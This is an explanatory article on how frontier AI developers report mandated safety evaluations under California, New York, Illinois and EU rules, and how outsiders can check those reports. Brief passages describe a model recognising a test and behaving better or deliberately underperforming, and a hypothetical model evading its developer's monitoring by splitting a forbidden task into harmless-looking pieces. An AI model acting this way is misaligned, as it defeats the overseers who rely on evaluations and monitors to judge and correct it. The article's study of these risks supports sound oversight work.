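# Public progress reporting and oversight of mandated evaluations of frontier AI models

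## What a mandated evaluation is and who must account for it

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and statutes usually identify them by the computing power used to train them. Since August 2025, legal duties to assess such models for severe risks have taken effect in the European Union and California, and New York and Illinois have enacted their own. The duties fall on the companies that build the models ("developers" in American law, "providers" in EU law). Public progress reporting means telling outsiders whether the developer did the required assessments, what it found, and what it changed as a result.

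Suppose a law requires a developer to test each new model for its ability to help with cyberattacks. A year after a model's release, a citizen wants to know whether the test happened. She can't rerun it, because she has no access to the version the company had in its laboratory, and she has no right to read the company's files. She has to rely on a document somebody else wrote, and what she learns depends on who had to write it and what the law let them leave out.

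An evaluation is a test or study of what a model can or tends to do, or of how well its safeguards work. Examples include giving a model a series of hacking exercises and paying people to try to persuade it to comply with requests it normally refuses. A mandated evaluation is one that a law, a regulator or a court requires. Developers also run many evaluations that nobody requires, and it is often unclear from a published result whether the evaluation was mandated. An audit checks whether the developer met its duties and told the truth about them. An auditor may rely on documents and interviews without ever running the model. An independent evaluator is an outside body that conducts evaluations or audits and reaches its own conclusions. A progress report is a dated account of which required evaluations the developer has done, what they found and what remains to be fixed, measured against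 earlier commitments.

Any such report can cover the results, whether the developer carried out the evaluation as required, or repairs. "The model completed 12 of 40 hacking exercises" is a result. "We ran the exercises on February 3, on the version we later released, as the law requires" is about whether the developer met its duty. "We then trained the model to refuse these requests, and on a second run it completed 2 of 40" describes a repair and gives evidence that it worked. Scores alone don't show that the developer met its duty, because it can publish careful results from an early version and never test the one it ships. A developer can also run every test on time, find something alarming and release the model unchanged.

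### The regimes in December 2026

California's law set the pattern for the other states. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and asked a group of scholars for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended making companies publish information about their systems and building ways to check their safety claims independently, an approach it summed up as "trust but verify". Newsom signed SB 53, the law that resulted, on September 29, 2025, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives its effective date as January 1, 2026. The enacted text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places its main duties on "large frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with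 their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and on March 27, 2026, she signed an amendment she had negotiated with the legislature, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the original article with one that follows California's closely, often word for word. Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The law takes effect in two stages, most of it in January 2027 (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). California, New York and Illinois now share one regulatory template, to which Illinois has added a compulsory outside audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier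 AI Safety Law* (2026).

The shared template defines "catastrophic risk" more narrowly than a newcomer might guess. It covers only the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack therefore counts when the model acts more or less alone, but not when it helps a human hacker. On a strict reading, the test that the citizen asking about cyberattacks has in mind may never have been part of the statutory duty, even if the developer ran it.

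In Europe the central provision is Article 55 of the AI Act, which covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) describes three linked obligations: to conduct and document evaluations, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), to keep structured documentation, and to report serious incidents. A Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply, spells these out for models trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. Signatories evaluate a model before release and document this in a Model Report.

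The American federal government has instead chosen a voluntary approach. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), better known as Executive Order 14409, gave agencies 60 days from June 2, 2026 to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The Director of the National Security Agency uses that process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The order also told the agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. It expressly provides that this does not authorize compulsory licensing or preclearance. The order's commands are addressed to agencies, so a developer that declines to take part breaks no rule. A review under the order is therefore not strictly a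 mandated evaluation, though it is the American scheme that deals most directly with cyberattacks.

| Regime | What must be assessed | Legal status, December 2026 | Starting date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with its Code of Practice | Systemic risks, through documented evaluations and adversarial testing | Binding law in force; signing the Code is voluntary | Duties from August 2025; enforcement possible from August 2026 | Christoph |
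| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risks, as the developer's own published framework provides | In force | January 1, 2026 | AGORA; Davis Wright Tremaine |
| New York RAISE Act | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Enacted and amended, not yet in force | January 1, 2027 | New York State Senate; New York State Senate (code page) |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same, plus yearly audits of compliance | Enacted, not yet in force | January 1, 2027 for most provisions; January 1, 2028 for frameworks and audits | Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*; Wilson Sonsini |
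| Executive Order 14409 | Advanced cyber capabilities, if the developer takes part | Order in effect; participation voluntary | Signed June 2, 2026; 60 days for agencies to set up the process | White House |

The Illinois text gives no separate start date for the duty to publish a report on each new model, so that duty appears to begin in January 2027. The report must summarise the assessments that the developer made under its framework, but Illinois doesn't require a framework until January 2028. Until then, developers will presumably summarise the assessments they made under their California frameworks.

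### A duty to test and a duty to follow one's own plan

The EU rules require a developer to evaluate its model, but none of the three state laws does so explicitly. SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework, a document that describes how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must address ten topics, including how the developer defines dangerous levels of capability, how it tests for them and how it uses third parties. The law doesn't specify which tests to run, what counts as passing or how often to test. But because the developer must "comply with" its framework, it is legally bound to do whatever it promises there.

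This difference determines what a progress report can be measured against. An EU developer that never evaluated its model has broken the law whatever its own documents say, but a California developer that never ran a particular cyber test has broken the law only if its framework promised that test. Checking a California developer's compliance therefore requires the version of its framework that applied on the day of release. A developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. It could drop a test from its framework in May and skip that test in June without breaking the law, although it would have to give its reasons publicly.

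There is a good case for this arrangement. Bommasani and colleagues point to the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation, and any specific test written into statute would probably be outdated within a year or two. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put SB 53 into practice, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law trusts them to design their practices and disclose the evidence, while government checks their claims and gathers material for better rules later. There is some support for this in Europe, where Christoph reports that evaluation methods are moving faster than the formal standards that would make results comparable. A duty to test still leaves much room to argue over whether the evaluation was any good. EU developers under the Code also write their own frameworks, so in practice the EU differs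 from the states only in degree.

The trouble with the state model is that it rewards vague commitments. Suppose one developer's framework commits it to running a named set of cyber tests on the final version of every model and giving an outside evaluator 20 working days with it, while another's says only that it will "conduct evaluations as appropriate". An auditor could check the first commitment line by line but could hardly ever show a breach of the second, so only the first developer runs much legal risk. New York's amended law sets a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and failing to comply with one's own framework counts as a violation. The pre-enactment version of the Illinois General Assembly's bill set the same amounts.

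Some provisions discourage vagueness. New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California asks only how the developer "approaches" it. All three states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and forbid large developers to make such statements about compliance with their frameworks, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. These provisions help, but a ban on false statements seldom applies to vague promises.

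Legislators considered stricter texts. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the vetoed SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits, and the drafters of SB 53 also removed requirements to disclose testing. New York's bill, as the legislature first passed it, would have prohibited the deployment of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The state set this standard, and a court could have applied it without looking at what the developer had promised. The 2026 amendment dropped this prohibition, kept the duty to follow a plan, and cut the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million.

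### From the developer to the public

Accountability for an evaluation runs from the developer to the evaluator, the regulator, a legislature or court, and finally the public. Information is lost along the way, though in a less regular pattern than this order suggests.

The developer has access to unreleased versions of the model, the full record of every test run, including failed ones, and the discussions that led to release, while an outside evaluator sees only what the developer chooses to show. California and New York require a large developer to disclose how far third-party evaluators took part in its assessments, but their laws give those evaluators no right of access. A developer could lawfully report that they took no part, unless its framework promised more. From 2028, Illinois will give auditors a right to unredacted documents.

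Regulators see more than the public about only some matters. California's Office of Emergency Services receives a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from a developer's internal use of its own models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. In New York, the state office must agree to any other schedule. Regulators also receive reports of critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Public-records laws in all three states exempt both kinds of report. For the evaluation of a model at release, however, SB 53 requires the developer to publish its summary on its website but not to send the state anything further. The developer must keep any text it redacts for five years, but the sections of SB 53 on publication and reporting give the Office no power to demand that text or the test records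 behind the summary. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the law as empowering government to verify what companies claim, but those sections give officials little information for verifying claims about evaluations before release. The same writers also say that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem.

Legislators receive even less information than regulators. From January 1, 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about incidents. Similar reports begin in New York in 2028 and in Illinois in 2029, and in both states the agency may add whatever it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. None of the three states is required to list which developers carried out which evaluations. Courts become involved only when somebody sues, and New York's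 law creates no right for private citizens to do so, which leaves the Attorney General. A judge hearing such a case could order the developer to produce its test records and so might learn more than the regulator did, but the Attorney General would first need grounds to suspect that something was missing.

A year after a model's release, a citizen in California can go to the developer's website and read its framework and the report published with the model. If the developer promised a cyber test in the framework and describes one in the report, she has the developer's word that the test was run, and the developer can be penalised if that is false. If the report mentions only "evaluations in line with our framework", she can't tell whether the developer skipped a test or ran it and summarised it loosely. She may also find nothing published since the release, because the law requires a new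 report only when the developer releases a new or substantially modified model. The developer must also review its framework every year, but it need not publish anything if the review leads to no material change.

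## What a progress report must contain and what it may withhold

Nobody can check a claim of "evaluations in line with our framework", because it leaves out which evaluations the developer ran and what the framework required. A progress report that citizens could check would start with the law or promise behind each of the developer's duties, the deadline, and a separate line for every required evaluation, finished or not. Each line would give the exact version of the model, how the evaluators tested it and with what access, the result with its margin of error, and any departure from the plan. The report would also give the status of earlier recommendations, because new findings don't show whether the developer fixed the old problems. The three state laws don't require a report with all these parts, so for now the fullest descriptions of one come from researchers.

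### Twenty evaluations in one quarter

A hypothetical developer's framework commits it to finishing 20 evaluations of a new model by March 31. By that date, it has finished 14. The model passes 12 of these by staying below the ability level that the framework treats as dangerous, and fails the other two.

The developer can truthfully announce that "12 of 14 evaluations passed", or 86%, even though it has shown its model to pass only 12 of the 20 evaluations it owed, or 60%. If the model passes all six remaining evaluations, the final count will be 18 of 20, and if it fails them all, the count will stay at 12. The evidence on March 31 is therefore compatible with a final pass rate anywhere from 60% to 90%, and the announced figure is near the top of that range. The six late evaluations may well differ from the other 14, so the announced figure may be a poor forecast. An evaluation that needs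 outside specialists or weeks of work with human volunteers is more likely to run late than a set of multiple-choice questions, and it is often more demanding.

By June 30 the developer could improve its figures just by shortening the list, without running any tests or changing the model.

| Position | Required | Done | Passed | Passed, of those done | Passed, of those required | Passed, of the original 20 |
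|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 31 | 20 | 14 | 12 | 86% | 60% | 60% |
| June 30, after dropping one failed evaluation | 19 | 13 | 12 | 92% | 63% | 60% |
| June 30, after dropping the six unfinished evaluations | 14 | 14 | 12 | 86% | 86% | 60% |

A reader who distrusts "12 of 14" and asks for the required total can still be misled, because the developer controls that total too. Only the last column does not change. A California developer may lawfully shorten its list by amending its framework, sometimes with good reason. A test on which every new model scores close to 100% no longer distinguishes between them, and evaluators sometimes find faulty questions. The remedy is to keep a retired evaluation on the list with its last result, the date and the reason for dropping it. If the developer substitutes a new test, it can run both for one quarter so that readers can see whether a change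 in score came from the model or the test.

### What stands behind a "pass"

Whether a model passes depends on dozens of choices about how to test it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed standard for recording those choices. It covers benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The team started from a checklist that one member had written for analysing test reports. Three lead authors extended it separately, merged their drafts, and revised the result after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people then used a near-final version to score two published reports and see whether their scores were similar, and the team clarified the wording in response.

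The standard has 28 criteria in six groups. They cover the threat that a test relates to, how its designers built and graded it, how the evaluators drew out the model's best performance ("elicitation"), the scores, a point of comparison such as human experts, and how the developer interpreted the results. Many criteria guard against a specific way of misleading readers. A report must state which versions of the model the evaluators tested and whether any was identical to the one released. If they tested only an earlier version, the report must estimate how much its abilities differ from the released model's to earn full credit. The report must give the number of questions the model answered and, if these were only part of the test, explain how the evaluators chose them. It must state which safeguards were active, because a model that refuses to answer may appear not to know the answer. It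 should also describe the results that would have led the developer to the opposite conclusion and state whether the developer registered them in advance.

The criterion on uncertainty matters because a report that prints only "pass" can hide how uncertain the result is. Suppose one of the invented developer's 12 passes rests on a 50-question test with a danger level of 65%, and the model got 30 questions right, or 60%. If the questions are a sample of all those the designers might have asked, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 74%. The model passed, but the test can't distinguish it from one above the danger level.

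STREAM grades only the quality of reporting. A developer can meet all 28 criteria with a badly designed test, as long as the developer gives outsiders enough information to see that the design is bad. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the criteria to the developers' spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Seven of the criteria were not met by any of the reports. All three lacked sample questions, a full account of elicitation, and concrete conditions that would have falsified their conclusions. Other details appeared in some reports but not others. For a virology test, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no scores for human experts, while OpenAI and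 Anthropic gave expert scores but no confidence intervals. Google DeepMind compared its model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could tell that it had improved but not whether it was worrying. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model beat them on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. Anthropic's report described a private set of 33 questions on bioweapons but included no sample, so readers can't tell whether the questions required planning or only the recall of facts.

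The format of a test can affect whether a new model appears to have improved. The Virology Capabilities Test, designed by the biosecurity group SecureBio, measures whether a model can find what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question, on which o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, so o3 appeared to be no better. SecureBio recommends a harder version in which the model must pick out every correct answer. When SecureBio ran that version itself, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI wasn't concealing anything, since it had stated which format it used and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards. But a reader of OpenAI's report had no way to know that the easier format might have been unable to measure further improvement.

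Reed and colleagues, who all helped write STREAM, applied it to reports that predate it. Their findings show what three comparatively open companies thought worth including before the checklist existed, but not whether reporting has improved since. The researchers' impression, though, was that reports were becoming more detailed.

None of STREAM's criteria covers whether the model may have recognised that it was being tested. A model that infers this may behave better than it would in use, or deliberately do badly at a task where success would get it restricted. Suppose the invented model breaks a rule in 18 of 200 test runs (9%). In 30 of those runs it remarks in its written reasoning that the scenario looks artificial, and it breaks the rule in one of them (3%), compared with 17 of the other 170 (10%). The gap would be a reason to suspect that the model breaks the rule more than 9% of the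 time with real users. A report should therefore state whether anyone looked for such remarks, how often they appeared, and whether the results differed when they did. Finding none wouldn't rule out that the model recognised the test, since it can do so without saying so in writing.

### The evaluators and their terms

A report could satisfy STREAM and still leave out who paid the evaluators and how long they had with the model. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) proposed a format for reporting this context in *Audit Cards*. A developer or auditor can publish the card separately or as part of a longer report. The researchers scored 25 papers on AI evaluation by how strongly each recommended reporting particular details, then refined the result through interviews with 10 experts, including people who design evaluations and write the reports. Three principles apply throughout the card: justify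 the choices made, state the assumptions, and admit the limitations. The rest of the card consists of six features.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports, published between 2023 and 2025 by developers and outside evaluators, on how much of this information they already contained. They gave each feature 2 points for full treatment, 1 for minimal treatment and 0 if it was absent.

| Feature | What the card should give | Average score, out of 2 |
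|---|---|---|
| Who | The auditors' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| What | Scope and goal, type of evaluation, plans to repeat it, and what would make the findings obsolete | 1.25 |
| How | Procedures, and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
| Access | Depth of access to the system, and the time, money and computing power available | 0.35 |
| Integrity | How the auditors were chosen and paid, and conflicts of interest | 0.15 |
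| Review | Independent review, a summary for non-specialists, and a route for corrections | 1.10 |

The reports scored low on the features that a sceptical reader would check first. Only three of the 20 gave any detail on selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and those three mostly described the terms for people who took the tests for comparison, not for the evaluators. Seven stated what resources the evaluators had. One interviewee said that report writers leave such matters out because they lack time or think a technical description is enough to show the quality of the work.

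No report stated when its findings would become obsolete. This is a serious gap in a progress report, because developers keep changing models after release. An evaluation from January may no longer describe the model in June if the developer has retrained it or connected it to new tools. A line in the invented report could carry the note "valid until the next substantial retraining". After that retraining, the developer would have to move the evaluation from "passed" back to "due".

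The scoring was coarse and rewarded disclosure rather than good practice. A report that admitted to having had no outside review, and justified this, would have earned full marks for review. Of 21 laws, official frameworks and company policies that Staufer and colleagues examined, only two called for reports to describe the evaluators' access and resources, and eight covered integrity. That survey predates SB 53 and its disclosure rule on third-party evaluators.

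### How an outsider can dispute a claim

Suppose the citizen, or a virologist who knows the test, thinks that one of the 12 passes is wrong. She needs a way to object and some assurance that the developer will answer. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews 68 papers on evaluation reporting and builds from them a reporting format that includes a procedure for such challenges. Under this procedure, the report links to a submission form and identifies the team responsible for responding. The developer publishes in advance the team's criteria for reviewing objections and its deadlines for replying and deciding. If the team confirms the error, the developer corrects the report or evaluates the model further.

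Dhar and colleagues tried to fill in the format for three existing models and found no structured procedure of this kind for any of them. The documentation for OLMo 2, an openly released model, described no process for reporting flaws. Alibaba listed community contacts for Qwen3, and Google's instructions for Gemini Flash 2.0 directed users to a developer forum. They also found claims with too little detail to dispute. OLMo 2's safety results were reported as a single average over six sets of tests, so nobody could dispute the result of any one set, and Google's announcement mentioned an internal safety review without giving its findings.

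The study covered only three models, two of them small, so it is weak evidence about how frontier developers handle objections. Dhar and colleagues call their format preliminary and haven't yet tested it with users. But the procedure would require few resources. Its most valuable part is probably the published deadline, since a developer can otherwise leave an awkward objection "under review" until the model is out of date.

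### What a developer may leave out

Some of the information needed to check a report is dangerous to publish, commercially valuable or both. Under SB 53, a developer may redact what it publishes where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must explain what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. Legal privilege, which keeps communications between lawyers and their clients confidential, isn't on the list, but a company will probably invoke it if its lawyers have investigated a failed evaluation. In American law the privilege protects the communication and not the underlying facts, so it could justify leaving out a lawyer's memo on whether the company broke its own framework, but not the test score that prompted the memo.

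The developers' case for confidentiality is strongest for some of the details that outsiders most want. To show that a low score reflects a weak model and not a half-hearted test, a developer has to describe how hard its staff tried, including any tricks they used to get past the model's safeguards, which would also work for an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues accept that a developer sometimes can't demonstrate a thorough effort without giving such details away. A malicious reader may also learn from a realistic question about turning a pathogen into a weapon which step matters. Publishing a test's questions can also spoil the test, because they may end up in the training data of later models, which then score well from memory. Techniques for getting more out of a model are worth money, and a company that describes them fully gives them to its competitors. A developer can restore an overcautious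 redaction in the next quarter's report, but it can't take back a dangerous detail once others have copied it.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, discuss assessments in which outside evaluators have employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. They note that developers may worry about evaluators seeing intellectual property unrelated to their task, and about them uncovering improprieties that would bring reputational or legal trouble. The second worry has some merit. If employees expect every doubt they write down to appear in public or in a lawsuit, the company has a reason to run fewer exploratory tests and keep thinner records, so even a complete public report would contain little information. On this argument, outsiders may learn more in the long run if a company can keep frank records confidential, provided that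 somebody independent reads them. That condition is hard to meet in California at present because SB 53's reporting rules let officials demand so little.

These arguments justify removing details from an evaluation, but only rarely removing the whole evaluation. McCaslin and colleagues show the difference with an invented sample question about modifying a pathogen. They black out the pathogen's name and the trait to be enhanced, and they omit four steps of the procedure from the answer, noting that about 600 words are missing. The reader still learns what kind of task it was, how hard it was relative to the rest of the test, and how much text was removed.

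If even that would reveal too much, STREAM allows a developer to withhold the details without losing credit if it gives them to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes a statement from that party in the report. This is a sensible compromise, but readers must then trust the third party instead of the developer, so the statement's wording matters a good deal. "We received the full list of prompts" establishes only that the list exists. A more useful statement would give a judgement that the institute can be held to, such as "We read the full list and consider the effort adequate for an attacker with a month to spend."

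### Versions for different readers

Instead of one heavily redacted report, a developer could write several for different readers. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed such a scheme before any of the current state laws existed. Details of how a developer builds its models, including current training runs, would go only to government. Information about risks, incidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute information themselves. Kolt and colleagues conceded that the categories overlap. A new technique for making a model follow its instructions is both a safeguard and a commercial advantage, so it isn't clear who should see it.

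Their scheme includes no version for the general public, so it leaves open how a public version should relate to a confidential one. One workable rule would be for both to contain the same lines and verdicts and differ only in the detail beneath them. The invented developer could then keep its prompts, its methods for defeating safeguards and the names of pathogens in the confidential version. It would still have to show the public all 20 lines, 14 of them complete, including two failures. If it could drop whole lines from the public version, it could leave out the six incomplete ones and go back to reporting 12 passes out of 14 instead of 12 out of 20, and nobody outside the government would know.

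A developer that decides which information is sensitive enough to redact also has a conflict of interest. The issue became pressing in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators whether or not its competitors did the same. Such a commitment achieves much less if the company can cut whatever the evaluators find. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the developer see the report before publication and have a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information. The evaluators would keep editorial control, so that the developer couldn't remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable, and they would indicate whether any redaction was material to the report's conclusions. These recommendations are for voluntary arrangements and aren't law. SB 53 requires a developer to explain its redactions but doesn't require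 anyone to state whether the missing text would change a reader's conclusions.

A statement on whether a redaction is material helps readers judge a report's conclusion while revealing almost nothing secret. If the evaluators remove a pathogen's name and mark the removal immaterial, a reader can rely on the conclusion as printed. If they mark it material, the reader knows that the conclusion depends on something she can't see, and can ask whether a regulator has seen it. These statements work less well in a developer's own report, because the developer that wanted the redaction also decides whether to call it material.

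The rule against removing unfavourable findings is hard to apply because the most unfavourable findings are often the most dangerous to publish. If evaluators discover that a model can evade the developer's monitoring by splitting a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces, publishing the finding would embarrass the company and also tell attackers what to try. A developer could sincerely cite security as its reason for removing the whole passage. The report should instead disclose at once that the problem exists and how severe it is, and withhold the method until the developer has repaired the fault. In the invented report, the entry might read: "Failed on June 12. Method of evasion withheld until repair, due August 15. Redaction material to the conclusion, in the evaluators' judgement."

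## Reports written by the developer

California and the European Union both require developers to report on their own evaluations, but for different readers. California requires fairly short documents that anyone can download. The EU's main document is much longer and goes to a regulator, and the public may see only a summary of it, or nothing.

### The California documents

A large developer in California publishes its safety framework and then, by the day it releases a new model, a transparency report. The statute, in AGORA's copy, requires every frontier developer to state the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and to give the public a way to contact it. A large developer must also summarise the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and any other steps it took to follow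 the framework. Companies with less than $500 million in revenue can release a frontier model without publishing anything about catastrophic risk.

The duty covers only the assessments the developer has conducted. The hypothetical developer that had finished 14 of its 20 evaluations by March 31 could release its model that day and satisfy this provision by summarising those 14, without listing the other six. If its framework promised all 20 before release, it would have broken the framework, but a reader could discover this only by comparing the summary with the framework.

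The statute lets a developer put all this in a larger document such as a system card, the account of tests and safeguards that leading companies were already publishing with their main models. This avoids duplicate work and probably gives the public more detail than a bare statutory summary would. But a system card makes a poor progress report, because it can mix required and voluntary evaluations without distinguishing them, and it describes the model at a single point in time. If a developer reports a fault in January and promises to fix it, the card for the next model in June can leave it out.

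A developer must produce a transparency report only for a model it makes available to others, not for one it keeps for its own use or lends to outsiders mainly for testing. For internal use, the developer must periodically send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk, but the statute leaves the number and depth of these assessments to the developer's framework. The Office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know, so outsiders can't tell how long a given summary is.

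The employees who ran the tests are best placed to expose a false report, and SB 53 protects some of them, namely those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not prevent these employees from reporting a suspected violation to the Attorney General or a federal authority, or punish them for doing so, if they have reasonable cause for their belief. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. A covered engineer who knows that her company never ran a cyber test described in its system card can therefore lawfully report this. Such a report is probably the most likely way for the state to learn of the falsehood, but it depends on an employee being willing to come forward.

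### The European Model Report

In Europe, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, reads these reports. Developers that decline to sign the Code of Practice can show compliance with the AI Act by other means (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the whole Code, while xAI has signed only the safety chapter, according to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

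The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires signatories to give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time they put a model on the market. This report must contain far more than SB 53 requires. The developer must argue in detail that the model's systemic risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that argument would no longer hold. It must give all the evaluation results that bear on those risks, explain how it ran and scored the tests, and include at least five samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The samples must be random, which prevents the developer from picking the most reassuring ones. The report must also describe the access and resources that internal and outside evaluators had. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the reports they scored left this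 out. A developer that used no outside evaluator must justify this under the Code's exceptions.

The AI Office receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. A developer can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith and has already received an interim report with the main justification.

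For its most capable models, a signatory must then send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if the Code's criteria class it as at least as safe as a suitable reference model. A serious incident, a better test or a planned change to the model can require an earlier update. For a planned change, the developer must finish the new assessment before releasing it. Every update includes a changelog. California doesn't require a dated series of reports like this on the same model.

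The Code also requires the closest thing to a progress report in either regime. Every 12 months, or sooner if it has grounds to doubt its framework, a signatory must assess whether it has followed that framework. The assessment records any lapses since the previous assessment, gives the reasons for them, and includes a plan to fix the problem where further lapses are likely. The Code's notification rule covers the framework and its updates but doesn't mention this assessment. The AI Office could presumably ask for it, but the public has no right to see it.

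The public learns little from any of this. Under the publication rule reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, a signatory publishes summaries of its framework and Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summaries may omit sensitive commercial information and need only describe the results and safeguards at a high level. Someone interested in a cyber test may therefore learn more from a model's California report than from anything published in Europe, even though officials in Brussels have received a much better account.

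| Document | Written for | What the public sees | When the developer must renew it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California framework | The public | Everything except redactions | Yearly review; new text within 30 days of a material change | Readers, against earlier versions; the Attorney General, in court |
| California transparency report | The public | Everything except redactions | With each new or substantially modified model | Readers, against the framework; the Attorney General, in court |
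| California summary of internal-use risks | Office of Emergency Services | Nothing | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | The Office, but without a right to the records behind it |
| EU framework | AI Office | A summary, if necessary | As appropriate, with an assessment at least every 12 months | AI Office |
| EU Model Report | AI Office | A summary, if necessary | Every six months for the most capable models, or when the safety argument weakens | AI Office, which since August 2026 can enforce requests for information and access to the model |

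### Why lawmakers let developers report on themselves

Only the developer has full access to its models and test records, so nobody else could have written a first report. Companies had already begun to write such documents before California's SB 53 made them mandatory. In the law's findings, the California Legislature said that the major developers had made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them were reporting consistently or sufficiently.

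Developer reporting could begin quickly. SB 53 took effect three months after Governor Newsom signed it, and the final Code appeared on July 10, 2025, about three weeks before the EU duties began. Compulsory audits would have taken longer to arrange. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly third-party audits, but only from 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law dropped this requirement. Illinois is starting its own audits in 2028, so it is counting on the industry to grow faster.

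Legislatures were also willing to pass disclosure rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state proposals had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. It is hard to know how many legislators preferred disclosure on its merits rather than settling for it.

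A better argument for written reports than convenience is that they record what a company said on a given date. Suppose a developer writes in January that it tested the released version of a model for hacking skills, and two years later logs from an employee or a lawsuit show that it tested only an earlier version. The company can't deny having made the original claim. Like the ban on false statements, this works only when the statement is specific, and several groups of researchers have tried to measure how specific the documents are.

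### How much the documents contain

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest measurement, scoring 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data and energy, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use afterwards. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices. For the other six, the researchers collected public information, partly with AI agents whose findings they checked by hand. IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

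The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, not far above the 37 of the first edition in 2023. Part of the fall may come from changes in measurement, because the team rewrote the indicators for 2025 and added companies it had never scored, including xAI. But the new companies can't account for all of it, because Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14. Google, Anthropic and Amazon lost between two and six, which may reflect the new indicators rather than any change in behaviour. Wan and colleagues did find that some companies were clearly disclosing less. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

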